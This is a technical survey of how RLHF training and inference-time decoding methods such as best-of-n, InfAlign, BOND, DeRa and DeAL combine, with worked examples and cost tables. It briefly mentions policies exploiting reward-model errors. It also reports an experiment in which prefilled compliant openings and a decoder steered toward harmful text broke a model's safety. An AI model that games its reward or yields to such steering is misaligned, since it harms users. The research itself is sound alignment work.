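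The more thorough remedy is to collect new comparisons of the trained policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their RL curve to estimate the benefit. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the reward is

R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d + β · ln k)

Two rounds therefore add about 0.69 · β · d to the result of one. The same reasoning suggests that a developer could treat RL as the first round and decoding as the second, and retrain the reward model in between. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same after retraining and that distances add up across rounds, but Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. The formula also cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds, and retraining does not reduce the plain noise that α reflects.

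Uesato and colleagues saw no overlap between RL and voting in the experiment where they retrained their reward model every round. But they didn't run a comparison with an outdated reward model, so the weak starting policy may explain the result just as well. Each retraining also requires new labels, which are expensive to collect from people.

### A decoder that undoes what training rewarded

The last problem can occur even if every scorer is accurate. Suppose a developer uses the policy that Wu and colleagues trained on relevance, factuality and completeness and, to make answers more concise, adds a decoder that scores only relevance. Consider a true sentence that the relevance model marks as off topic but that raises the completeness score by 1. With the default weights, its training reward is 0.5 for factuality, −0.3 for relevance and 0.3 for completeness, a total of 0.5. At β = 0.3, ideal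 training makes the sentence e^(0.5/0.3), or about 5.3, times more likely than before, relative to ending the answer there.

The decoder scores the sentence −1 and an immediate ending 0. With λ = 1, it reduces the factor of 5.3 to about 1.9. With λ = 2, the factor is 0.7, so the sentence is less likely than before any training. A decoder that keeps the draft with the highest relevance score would drop the sentence whenever another draft left it out. Users would get short answers with gaps, much like those from the policy that Wu and colleagues trained with a higher relevance weight.

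No published experiment appears to have combined a decoder that steers for relevance with a model trained for completeness, but related results show the same kind of conflict. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained summarisers only for factual consistency, the summaries quickly became shorter and included fewer numbers, since a vague summary is less likely to contradict its source. In PPO-MCTS, which combines training with guided decoding, human judges found the text less on topic after the search had steered for tone.

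The decoder can avoid most of this conflict by scoring drafts with the whole weighted sum used in training and adding extra weight to relevance. In the example, the sentence would lose probability only if the extra weight exceeded the 0.5 it earns in total. Completeness can only be scored on a finished answer, so the simplest version is best-of-n over whole answers. This remedy is also untested on a stack, and it brings back the shared-error problem because the decoder would again use the reward models that trained the policy.

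## Can a model be trained for the decoder it will be used with?

Ordinary RLHF trains a policy to do well on a single answer, which can be the wrong target if a decoder will pick the best of several drafts. Suppose an answer's score is the fraction of the base model's answers that it is better than. Policy A always scores 0.60, while policy B scores 0.90 half the time and 0.10 the other half. On single answers, A averages 0.60 and B averages 0.50. With best-of-4, at least one of B's drafts scores 0.90 in 15 cases out of 16, so B's average rises to 0.85 while A's stays at 0.60. But if an attacker asks four times and keeps the worst answer, B's average falls to 0.15.

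Nakano and colleagues, who found that RL added little to best-of-64, suggested adapting the RL objective to the selection step. Several groups have since done so. Others have trained policies to imitate best-of-n, so that no selection step is needed.

### A win rate measured after decoding

The most general method is InfAlign, by Balashankar and colleagues. They treat a decoder as a function that turns the policy's distribution over answers into a new one. The inference-time win rate is how often an answer from the trained policy beats one from the base model when both have gone through the same decoder, with ties counting half. Training maximises

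inference-time win rate − β · KL(policy ‖ base model)

The penalty applies to the policy before decoding, because developers may also use the model in other ways and it should keep its general abilities.

Balashankar and colleagues prove that, for any decoder, ordinary RLHF with a suitably transformed reward gives the best policy, p*. RLHF with a reward R reweights the base model p₀ by exp(R/β), so setting R = β ln(p*/p₀) makes p* the solution. A developer can't use this formula directly, because calculating R requires knowing p*. The paper also shows that R for an answer equals the rate at which the inference-time win rate rises as the policy gives that answer more probability, measured at p*. The reward and the best policy therefore depend on each other. Updating them in turn would require summing over all possible answers and might not reach the best policy.

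Their practical method has three steps:

1. Calibrate: the base model writes 100 answers to each training prompt, and the reward model scores them. A new answer's calibrated score u is the share of these that it beats.
2. Transform: a function chosen for the decoder turns u into a new reward.
3. Train: PPO maximises the new reward with the usual KL penalty.

Rewards need calibration because a raw score of 1.7 may be excellent on one prompt and mediocre on another. On ten helpfulness prompts, the relation between an answer's raw score and its rank varied widely. Calibration estimates the share of a prompt's answers that score at or below any given reward. According to the bound in the paper, with 100 samples all these estimates are within 0.14 of the true shares with 95% probability.

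Calibration also makes the transformation easier to find. If no two answers tie, the base model's calibrated scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model or the reward. Balashankar and colleagues could therefore search for good transformations on a toy model whose "answers" are numbers between 0 and 1. This search works for any decoder that uses only the ranking of answers, such as best-of-n.

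### Which answers the new reward favours

For best-of-n, the ideal transformation is

Φ(u) = −n² · ∫ᵤ¹ F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ · vⁿ⁻¹ dv

where F(v) is the share of the policy's answers with a calibrated score below v. Raising one draft past the level v changes the outcome only if the other n − 1 drafts are all below v and the base model's best draft is close to v. The two factors in the integral represent these conditions. For n = 1 the formula gives u − 1, which is the calibrated score apart from a constant. For n = 4, before training has changed the policy, it gives a multiple of u⁷ plus a constant.

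F changes during training, so Balashankar and colleagues solved the formula by repeated approximation on the toy model. They found that simple exponentials do almost as well. These are e^(5u) for best-of-2 and e^(10u) for best-of-4. For worst-of-n, which models an attacker who keeps asking until the policy misbehaves, they are −e^(−5u) with two attempts and −e^(−10u) with four. Rescaled so that the worst answer earns 0 and the best earns 1, the rewards are:

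| Share of base answers beaten | Best-of-2 | Best-of-4 | Worst-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.632 |
| 50% | 0.076 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| 90% | 0.604 | 0.368 | 1.000 |

With best-of-4, improving a poor answer to an average one adds almost nothing to the reward, because the decoder would probably discard both. With worst-of-4, the same improvement raises the reward by 0.36, while making a good answer excellent adds almost nothing. The transformations also rank the two example policies correctly. Under e^(10u), B's average reward is about ten times A's, while under −e^(−10u), A scores −0.002 and B scores −0.18.

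The best-of-n transformation concentrates reward on the highest-scoring answers. Under e^(10u), the top 5% of the base model's answers receive 39% of the total reward, compared with 10% under the plain calibrated score. Answers that exploit an error in the reward model also tend to score highly, so training with this transformation may over-optimise sooner.

### Results on dialogue and summaries

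Balashankar and colleagues tested the method with PaLM 2 S as both policy and reward model, on helpfulness and harmlessness in Anthropic's dialogue data and on the quality of Reddit summaries. They compared it with PPO on the raw reward, IPO, and two methods that distil best-of-n into the policy, BonBon and BOND. The larger PaLM 2 M was the judge. Its choices matched those of humans on 76% to 78% of test pairs, about as often as human raters agree with each other.

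At similar KL divergences, the best-of-4 win rate was up to 3% higher than with the best competing method on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summaries. The worst-of-4 win rate on harmlessness was up to 5% higher. With 32 drafts, the gains on helpfulness and summaries were larger. The percentages are the largest gaps along each curve. A model rather than people judged the answers, and it came from the same model family as the reward model, so the two may share some errors.

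Calibration accounts for part of the advantage. With no decoder, PPO on the plain calibrated score beat the other methods on both dialogue tasks and matched them on summaries. Calibration took about 29% of total training time, although it runs only once per prompt. Balashankar and colleagues also found that InfAlign did about as well as one round of GRPO on single answers and better with best-of-4.

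### Training for at least one right answer

In mathematics and coding, where an answer is either right or wrong, a policy served with best-of-n needs only one good draft. Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, derived RL updates for this case. If p is the probability that the current policy fails on a problem, one version weights each correct solution by

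n · pⁿ⁻¹ · (1 − p) / (1 − pⁿ)

With n = 32, the weight is 0.85 for a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time, 0.13 at 10%, and almost zero at 50%. A policy that solves a problem half the time will almost never fail it 32 times in a row, so further training on that problem is wasted.

Gemma 2B, a small Google model, was trained on the MATH competition problems. Before this training, at least one of its 32 drafts was correct on 60.0% of problems, but a learned verifier selected a correct draft on only 26.8%. Training with the true answers as the reward raised the share of problems with a correct draft to 67.0%. Training with the verifier in the loop raised the share answered correctly after selection to 30.8%, and barely changed the share with a correct draft. Most of the gap between the two shares therefore comes from the verifier's choices, and better or more varied drafts can close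 only part of it.

Selection helped the trained policy about as much as the base model, raising the base model from about 22% to 26.8% and the trained policy from about 26% to 30.8%. Balashankar and colleagues object that this method has no KL penalty, so nothing keeps the policy close to the base model. The missing penalty matters less on mathematics than in open-ended dialogue, where the policy could lose other abilities.

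Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) extended the idea in *The Best of N Worlds* to rewards that don't simply mark an answer right or wrong. Their reward is the share of tests that a program passes, with no human feedback. They first showed that GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's success rate on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, from 21.1% to 25.7% with one attempt, but lowered it from 54.1% to 51.6% with 128 attempts.

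Their remedy credits each sampled program with the average best score across all groups of k samples that include it. Suppose four programs pass 0%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the tests, and k is 2. Their credits are 0.57, 0.57, 0.67 and 1.00. The two worst programs get the same credit, so training no longer discourages one more than the other.

The gain over ordinary RL was small. These are the average shares of tests passed by the best program:

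| Training | CodeContests, 1 attempt | CodeContests, 128 | LiveCodeBench, 1 attempt | LiveCodeBench, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 71.0% | 26.6% | 59.8% |
| Ordinary RL | 40.1% | 70.1% | 34.3% | 60.8% |
| Best-of-k objective | 37.0% | 71.8% | 33.8% | 61.6% |

Ordinary RL run for four times as long reached 62.7% on LiveCodeBench with 128 attempts, more than the new objective did in a single pass. Bagirov and colleagues sampled only eight programs per problem during training, so their objective could not directly target 128 attempts.

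### Putting the decoder into the weights

If generating several drafts per answer is impractical, a developer can train the policy to write what best-of-n would have selected. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is also a form of RLHF. The density of best-of-n at rank u, n · uⁿ⁻¹, equals n · exp((n − 1) · ln u). That is a tilt of the base model with reward ln u and β = 1/(n − 1), so best-of-8 corresponds to β = 1/7. The match is exact if answers never repeat, and *BOND* gives a correction for when they do.

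The reward ln u has nearly the opposite effect to e^(10u). Moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the 10th adds 2.3 to the reward, while moving it from the median to the very top adds only 0.69. A policy used without a decoder has to avoid bad answers itself, but with best-of-4, selection can filter out most of them. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that ln u is also harder to exploit, because it depends only on ranks and mainly penalises bad answers.

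*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) reports only marginal gains from fine-tuning the policy on the winning answers, the obvious way to distil best-of-n, partly because this discards the losing answers. Sessa and colleagues combined this fine-tuning with RL on the rank of each answer, since imitation alone tends to spread the policy too widely and RL alone can make it too narrow. They also distilled in rounds. The numbers of drafts multiply, so five rounds of best-of-2 reach best-of-32. On Gemma models, their method gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than standard RL algorithms.

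In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) trained a policy only to minimise the KL divergence from that policy to the best-of-n distribution. On controlled generation and summarisation, best-of-n itself worked best, but the distilled policy came closest to it and beat policies trained with the usual KL-penalised objective.

### If the deployed decoder is different

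Developers often change n after training, or switch the decoder off when traffic is heavy. An invented example shows what this could cost. Two policies are each about 0.63 nats from the base model. One has perfectly distilled best-of-4. The other writes an ordinary base-model answer three times in four and otherwise writes one from the top 1%. Judged by the reward model, they beat the base model this often:

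| Policy | One answer each | Best-of-4 for both |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled best-of-4 | 80% | 80% |
| Occasional top 1% | 62% | 83% |

The second policy is slightly better with the decoder and much worse without it.

In experiments, the mismatch has hurt performance less than this. Balashankar and colleagues found that e^(5u) worked better than e^(10u) for best-of-2 and worse for best-of-4, as the toy model had predicted, but both beat the competing methods for n = 2, 4 and 32. Exponential rewards also did better with a decoder that drafts answers until one beats 85% of the base model's, up to a limit of 32 drafts. Chow and colleagues found that training for best-of-32 improved accuracy for every n from 1 to 32 and at sampling temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. A real policy is far from its ideal, so training for many drafts can still improve single answers.

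Changing the scorer does more harm. Chow and colleagues found that best-of-32 with the learned verifier improved policies trained with the true answers much less than it improved the policy trained with that verifier. A developer who replaces the reward model after training may lose most of the benefit of training for the decoder.

### Sentence-level selection and dense rewards

The simplest way to use InfAlign with the fine-grained rewards of Wu and colleagues is to add up each answer's relevance, factuality and completeness rewards, calibrate the total, and transform it for best-of-n over whole answers. InfAlign's theory covers this without changes. But the policy would then receive only one reward, at the end of each answer, which worked much worse in the detoxification experiment than a reward after every sentence. A developer could provide more frequent rewards by training a value model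 to predict the transformed reward from unfinished text, then rewarding the policy after each sentence with the change in that prediction. Nobody appears to have tried this.

A decoder that selects sentence by sentence is harder to train for. The proof that a suitable reward exists still applies, because it covers any decoder, but the practical method doesn't. Which sentence the decoder keeps depends on the other drafts at that point and the text before it, not on the rank of the finished answer, so calibration would have to compare each sentence with base-model drafts that continue the same text. Balashankar and colleagues sampled 100 answers once per prompt and trained for the equivalent of 80 passes over the data. If the model writes a new answer on each pass, every sentence in it needs 100 new drafts, so calibration would take roughly 80 times as much compute and would account for most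 of the compute used in training.

The relevance and factuality models also give only two possible scores, so most drafts would tie. The weights Chow and colleagues derived for right-or-wrong rewards fit this case better. With eight drafts per sentence, a true sentence would get a weight of 0.67 if the policy is right 10% of the time and almost zero if it is right 75% of the time. But the formula assumes a scorer that makes no mistakes, and the factuality model misclassified 22% of sentences.

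Even with ideal training, blockwise selection may not be the right way to decode. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses rewards that add up over the parts of an answer, as those of Wu and colleagues do, and finds fundamental limits to blockwise selection. Scoring unfinished answers is another obstacle. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) addresses this by using a whole-answer reward model to guide the training of a step-level one, but uses the step-level model only during decoding.

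No published work appears to supply the missing method, though some projects match training to a step-level decoder in other ways. *AIRL-S* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy and a step scorer together. The scorer learns to tell steps in known correct solutions from steps the policy is currently writing. Its score for each step is part of the policy's reward, alongside GRPO on the final answer, and it also guides best-of-n, beam search or tree search at test time. Because the scorer keeps learning as the policy changes, it shouldn't fall behind the policy as the fixed scorer in *MATH-SHEPHERD* did.

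With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on three sets of competition problems was:

| Step scorer used | Policy alone | With best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| *MATH-SHEPHERD* scorer, fixed | 46.9% | 53.3% |
| Fixed scorer trained on DeepSeek data | 50.7% | 57.6% |
| Scorer trained with the policy | 55.3% | 61.3% |

Best-of-n added 6 to 7 points in every row, so joint training raised the starting point without making selection more useful. This is expected because Jin and colleagues' training objective doesn't include the decoder. A step gets the same reward whether the decoder writes one draft or 64. The feedback also comes from correct final answers rather than human judgments.

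*Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) comes closer to what a step-level decoder needs. It runs a tree search, fine-tunes a 3-billion-parameter model on the best paths found, and then uses that model to propose moves in the same search. The model learns to choose the next action from a partial solution, as it must during the search. But it learns by imitating successful paths, much as in distillation, and isn't rewarded for proposing varied moves for the search to choose from.

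## Which preferences belong in training and which in decoding?

Training suits preferences that are stable, shared by nearly all users, and important in many answers. Decoding suits preferences that differ between users or change often, provided a scorer can judge them before the answer is finished. A few preferences, such as refusing to help with violence, are probably worth the extra work of using both.

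### What decides where a preference goes

A preference's stability matters because each change to the balance of rewards requires another training run, which is hard to justify for one customer's preferred answer length.

The more answers a model will generate, the stronger the case for training, because training happens once but helps with every answer. When Mudgal and colleagues added passage selection to a DPO-trained model, 8 drafts worked as well as 32 without DPO, which saves 7,200 generated tokens on each 300-token answer.

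The choice also depends on how long users are willing to wait. A voice assistant has to start speaking almost at once, which favours training, whereas someone who requests a research report may not mind waiting ten minutes while a decoder compares drafts.

The last consideration is how well a scorer judges unfinished answers. In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared a reward model's score for the first third of an answer with its score for the whole. For answers longer than 128 tokens, the two scores had little correlation, even when the fragment ended at a natural break. They instead scored fragments by how much more probable DPO had made them, and repeatedly dropped poor fragments and extended good ones. This search won about 60% to 65% of comparisons against best-of-n when both used the same computation, and 55% when it used 6.3% as much.

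Some qualities show early. Qiu and colleagues point to evidence that the first few tokens often reveal whether an answer will be safe. Completeness, on the other hand, is hard to judge until the end. Together these considerations suggest the following division, which nobody has tested as a whole:

| Preference | Does it vary? | Can a scorer judge a fragment? | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| General helpfulness | Little | Poorly for tokens, better for passages | Training, plus a few drafts if time allows |
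| Factual accuracy | Hardly | Yes, once a sentence ends | Both, with separate scorers |
| Completeness | Somewhat | No | Training, or selection among finished answers |
| Length and tone | Between users and tasks | Fairly well | Decoding |
| Refusing harmful requests | Little | Often from the first words | Both |

### Changing the balance without retraining

Mudgal and colleagues showed how a decoder can balance two preferences. They used one prefix scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness and another for length. When the decoder chose passages by the first scorer alone, answers improved but also grew longer. They then ranked passages by a weighted sum of both scores, with a negative weight on length. This kept answers near their original length, but the win rate was lower than with the first scorer alone.

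Suppose passage A has a predicted helpfulness of 0.9 and always leads to a 400-token answer, while passage B has a predicted helpfulness of 0.7 and always leads to a 200-token answer. The length reward for an answer of T tokens is ln(T/1024), which gives −0.94 for A and −1.63 for B. With a length weight of 0, the decoder picks A. With a weight of −0.5, A's total is 0.9 + 0.47 = 1.37 and B's is 0.7 + 0.82 = 1.52, so the decoder picks B. The developer only has to change one number to get this result, whereas fine-grained RLHF would need another training run.

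The scorers also worked on models other than the one they were trained on. Mudgal and colleagues trained both on PaLM 2-XXS, then used the length scorer to guide PaLM 2-S and the helpfulness scorer to guide PaLM 2-XS. Without retraining, the decoder did about as well as best-of-K on the new models. This helps developers who often replace the base model and would otherwise have to rerun PPO or DPO each time. However, all three models belong to one family, so the scorers might not transfer as well to an unrelated model.

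Weighting separate reward models during decoding can give worse answers than using one combined reward model. In *DeAL*, Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) guided MPT-7B-Instruct with separate reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness. With equal weights, 77% of its answers to malicious questions were harmless, and 48% of its answers to ordinary requests were helpful. With a single reward model trained on both kinds of data, the figures were 100% and 67%. A developer who knows the right balance in advance may therefore get better results by building it into one reward model.

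### Adding decoding rules to RLHF

DeAL takes each of the k most probable next tokens and writes a short continuation from it, 32 tokens long in the tests with programmed rules. It then scores the longer text and chooses the token with the highest value of

log-probability of the text so far + λ · score of the continuation

The continuation gives the scorer more to evaluate than a fragment alone would. The scorer can be a reward model or a program, such as a word counter.

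In one test, two models summarised news articles in at most ten words. When only the prompt stated the limit, MPT-7B-Instruct obeyed it 3% of the time and Falcon-7B-Instruct 16%. Enforcing the limit in the decoder as well raised these figures to 53% and 73%, with no significant change in human ratings of the summaries. When the decoder enforced the limit but the prompt did not mention it, only 48% of Falcon's summaries were faithful to the article, compared with 79% for the prompt alone. Falcon was probably starting a longer summary, so its most likely next tokens did not lead to a good short one. Any preference that fits in a sentence should therefore also go into the prompt, which takes almost no effort.

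Huang and colleagues also ran all four combinations of RLHF and guided decoding on Dolly-v2-3B, a small open model, with the same holistic reward model at both stages. Human annotators judged the answers:

| Method | Harmless answers to malicious questions | Helpful answers to ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 33% | 43% |
| RLHF | 80% | 70% |
| DeAL | 83% | 53% |
| Both | 93% | 70% |

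RLHF removed 70% of the harmful answers when used without the decoder, and 59% of those that remained when the decoder was already in use, so the gains overlapped little. The decoder alone did much less for helpfulness, which fits the idea that harm shows up earlier in an answer. The sample was probably small, because every score in the table is a multiple of one thirtieth. If each test had 30 prompts, the gap between 93% and 83% is three answers.

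A further experiment supports enforcing safety at both stages. Huang and colleagues added the opening words of a compliant answer to each malicious question so that the model would continue that answer. MPT-7B-Instruct then gave harmless answers 17% of the time. A safety instruction in the prompt raised this to 20%, and DeAL raised it to 73%. However, when they used a harmlessness reward to steer a fine-tuned model towards harmful text, its safety behaviour broke in all four examples they tried. Safeguards in training and decoding therefore do not protect a model once an attacker controls the decoder.

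### Turning the effect of training up or down

Sometimes a developer wants more or less of everything that training did. DeRa provides this by raising the ratio between the trained model's probabilities and the base model's to a power m. In practice it works one token at a time. Each model gives every possible token a raw score (a logit) before converting the scores to probabilities, and the decoder uses

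m · trained model's logit + (1 − m) · base model's logit

An invented example shows the effect after the words "The third most common is":

| Next token | Base model | Trained model | Ratio | m = 0.5 | m = 2 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| carbon | 0.6000 | 0.300 | 0.5 | 0.447 | 0.103 | 0.001 |
| argon | 0.3000 | 0.600 | 2 | 0.447 | 0.823 | 0.487 |
| water | 0.0999 | 0.099 | 0.99 | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.005 |
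| xenon | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.507 |

Doubling the effect of training makes the right answer more likely. At m = 5, however, the most probable token is "xenon", to which neither model gave more than 0.1%. Training happened to multiply its tiny probability by ten, and the decoder amplified that increase. Such errors may explain why text loses coherence at high values of m. Liu and colleagues, who devised DeRa, also found that on one measure it drifted away from properly retrained models as m rose above 1.

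Liu and colleagues got their most useful result by weakening the training. Zephyr-7B is a chat model whose developers used DPO with a penalty of 0.1. Liu and colleagues decoded with values of m from 0 to 2 and found that the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, was already close to its peak at 0.5. They then retrained the model with a penalty of 0.2, which is theoretically equivalent to m = 0.5. The retrained model scored 7.23 out of 10 on MT-Bench, against 7.37 for the original. Its accuracy on GSM8K was 30.0%, whereas the original training had cut accuracy from 36.5% to 12.7%. Varying m during decoding let them find a better training setting with little compute, and the retrained model runs at normal speed.

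### Using the ratio as a reward

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* uses the same ratio more aggressively. The decoder first discards every token whose probability under the trained model is less than a tenth of the most probable token's. It then picks the remaining token with the highest ratio. In the example, the cutoff is 0.06, which excludes "xenon", so the decoder picks "argon". The method needs only the models from before and after DPO.

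In 502 comparisons on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 40 people preferred this method to greedy decoding from the DPO model 58.7% of the time and to best-of-2 73.5% of the time. On OLMo 2, an open model trained by other developers, GPT-4 Turbo preferred it to greedy decoding in 71.5% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter version and 75.2% for the 13-billion-parameter version. The method generated text at roughly half the usual speed on one GPU and three quarters of the usual speed on two.

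The results after PPO were mixed. Compared with greedy decoding, the average reward rose from 2.09 to 4.46 on one dataset and from 1.79 to 2.68 on another, but fell from 7.22 to 3.02 on a third. The researchers say this is because PPO doesn't preserve the gap between the two models that the method relies on. An ideal PPO policy would have the same gap as an ideal DPO policy, so real training departs from the formulas here too. Developers should test the method before adding it to an RLHF-trained policy. The method's lead also narrowed when DPO updated all the weights instead of a small set of added ones, probably because fuller training had left less for the decoder to improve.

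Training can also move a preference from the decoder into the weights. The researchers ran DPO on 10% of a preference dataset, then used the guided answers as the preferred examples for more DPO. The resulting model did almost as well as one trained on all the data. On two other datasets, a second round made the model worse.

### What one answer costs

Suppose an answer has 300 tokens. Count one call each time a model adds a token to one text or scores one text, and let the drafts run side by side. The passages in blockwise best-of-8 have 32 tokens, which makes ten selections per answer:

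| Method | Policy calls | Calls to another model | Steps before the first words appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 300 | 0 | 1 |
| DeRa or alignment-aware decoding | 300 | 300 | 1 |
| Blockwise best-of-8 | 2,400 | 80 | 33 |
| Best-of-32 | 9,600 | 32 | 301 |
| Tree search, 50 simulations | 15,000 | 15,000 | 100 |

Each scorer call reads 32 new tokens in blockwise selection and a whole answer in best-of-32. The figures for tree search assume that no part of the tree is reused and that the two models run one at a time.

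If each step takes 20 milliseconds, plain sampling finishes in six seconds. Best-of-32 takes about as long, but it shows nothing until the end and needs enough hardware to generate 32 drafts at once. Blockwise selection shows its first words after about two thirds of a second. Tree search takes up to ten minutes because each simulation depends on the one before it.

Blockwise selection can shift outputs further from the base policy than its compute use suggests. Ten selections among eight drafts have a KL bound of about 12 nats, compared with 2.5 for best-of-32. Mudgal and colleagues kept their comparisons below 10 nats because policies beyond that showed clear signs of over-optimisation. With 100-token passages, the bound falls to 3.6 nats for the same 2,400 policy calls, but the user waits about two seconds for the first words.

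### Cutting the delay

Much of this computation comes from having a large model write every draft. Geuter and colleagues' Guided Speculative Inference (GSI) uses a small model to draft for the large one. At each step of a solution, the decoder chooses among the small model's drafts by soft best-of-n, using rewards corrected for the mismatch between the two models. If the chosen draft's corrected reward is below a threshold, the large model writes its own drafts, and the decoder chooses among those.

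With a 1.7-billion-parameter drafter, a 14-billion-parameter target and four drafts, the decoder kept the small model's step 88% of the time. Geuter and colleagues report a 28% saving in the average time per problem, from 20.7 seconds when the large model wrote all the drafts to about 15.0. The times in their other three settings imply savings of about 17% to 26%. With 16 drafts, accuracy was about 3% lower in relative terms. The baseline already includes selection, so GSI makes guided decoding faster but not as fast as plain sampling. The 7-billion-parameter reward model also took a considerable share of the time, and a smaller one would save more time.

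*SPECS* (2025) describes the reverse order. Generation starts with the large model and switches to small-model drafts only when the reward is high, which avoids wasting drafts on solutions that are going badly. *SPECS* reports a better trade-off between delay and accuracy than an earlier method that starts with the small model. In the published results, *SPECS* did slightly better than GSI on olympiad problems, and GSI did better on MATH-500, by 11.5 points with four drafts, but the two groups tested on different samples of problems.

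*Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* removes the reward model from decoding. In ordinary speculative decoding, a small model proposes tokens and the large model rejects some of them so that the output follows its own distribution. This would erase any alignment the small model had. The researchers train the small model with DPO and change the rejection rule so that the output reflects the small model's preferences. Because the method is meant for a large model that has had no alignment training, it replaces RLHF rather than adding to it.

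### A pipeline for long factual answers

A developer who wants accurate answers to questions like those in QA-Feedback could combine the two methods as follows:

1. Train the policy with PPO on the relevance, factuality and completeness rewards, with the weights that Wu and colleagues used.
2. Train a separate factuality checker, starting from a different pretrained model and using new annotations, so that it shares fewer errors with the training reward. It reads the source passages and one finished sentence.
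3. Have the policy write a sentence and the checker accept or reject it. After a rejection the policy tries again, up to four attempts in total. If all four fail, the decoder leaves the sentence out.

Accepting the first sentence that passes the factuality check is safer than keeping the highest-scoring one, because factuality rewards on their own favour short, vague sentences. Any true sentence can pass, so the policy's training still determines what the answer covers.

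The trained policy's sentences had a factuality score of 0.816, so suppose 18.4% of them are false. If the checker rejects 80% of false sentences and 10% of true ones, it would accept 77% of drafts and reduce the share of false sentences to 4.8%. The policy would write about 1.3 drafts per sentence, or 390 tokens for a 300-token answer, far fewer than any of the selection methods in the cost table would generate.

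This assumes that a second attempt is as likely to be right as the first, but the policy will get some facts wrong every time. If half of the false sentences are of this kind, about 8% of the sentences in the final answer are false, and the decoder leaves out about 4% of the planned sentences. More drafts would not fix these repeated errors, though better source passages might.

Wu and colleagues tested the first step on a small model. Xiong and colleagues tested the accept-or-retry loop with a judge of mathematical steps, but not on the policy they had fine-tuned using that judge. Mudgal and colleagues selected passages on top of a preference-trained model, using a holistic reward and DPO. *WizardMath* used different reward models for training and selection in its mathematics experiments and found no clear advantage in using different ones. Nobody appears to have run a separate factuality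 checker on a policy trained with fine-grained human feedback, so the 5% and 8% are only estimates.

### What is known about deployed systems

No developer of a widely used assistant appears to have fully described a system that uses a verifier in both training and decoding. The public information is mostly about training. Qiu and colleagues note that Llama 2's developers combined best-of-n with PPO over several rounds of fine-tuning, and that Llama 3's developers used best-of-n to produce training data. In both cases the developers selected among answers before release, and users received a single answer from the trained model.

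The best-documented systems from 2025 and 2026 that use a verifier in both training and decoding are closer to research projects than to products. *DeepSeekMath-V2*, for proofs, and *SWE-TRACE*, for coding agents, both work in fields where mistakes are relatively easy to spot and users can wait for an answer. *KARL*, which uses a value model, follows the same design more loosely. None of the three reports how much a verifier at decoding time improves a policy already trained on human judgments of relevance, factuality and completeness.
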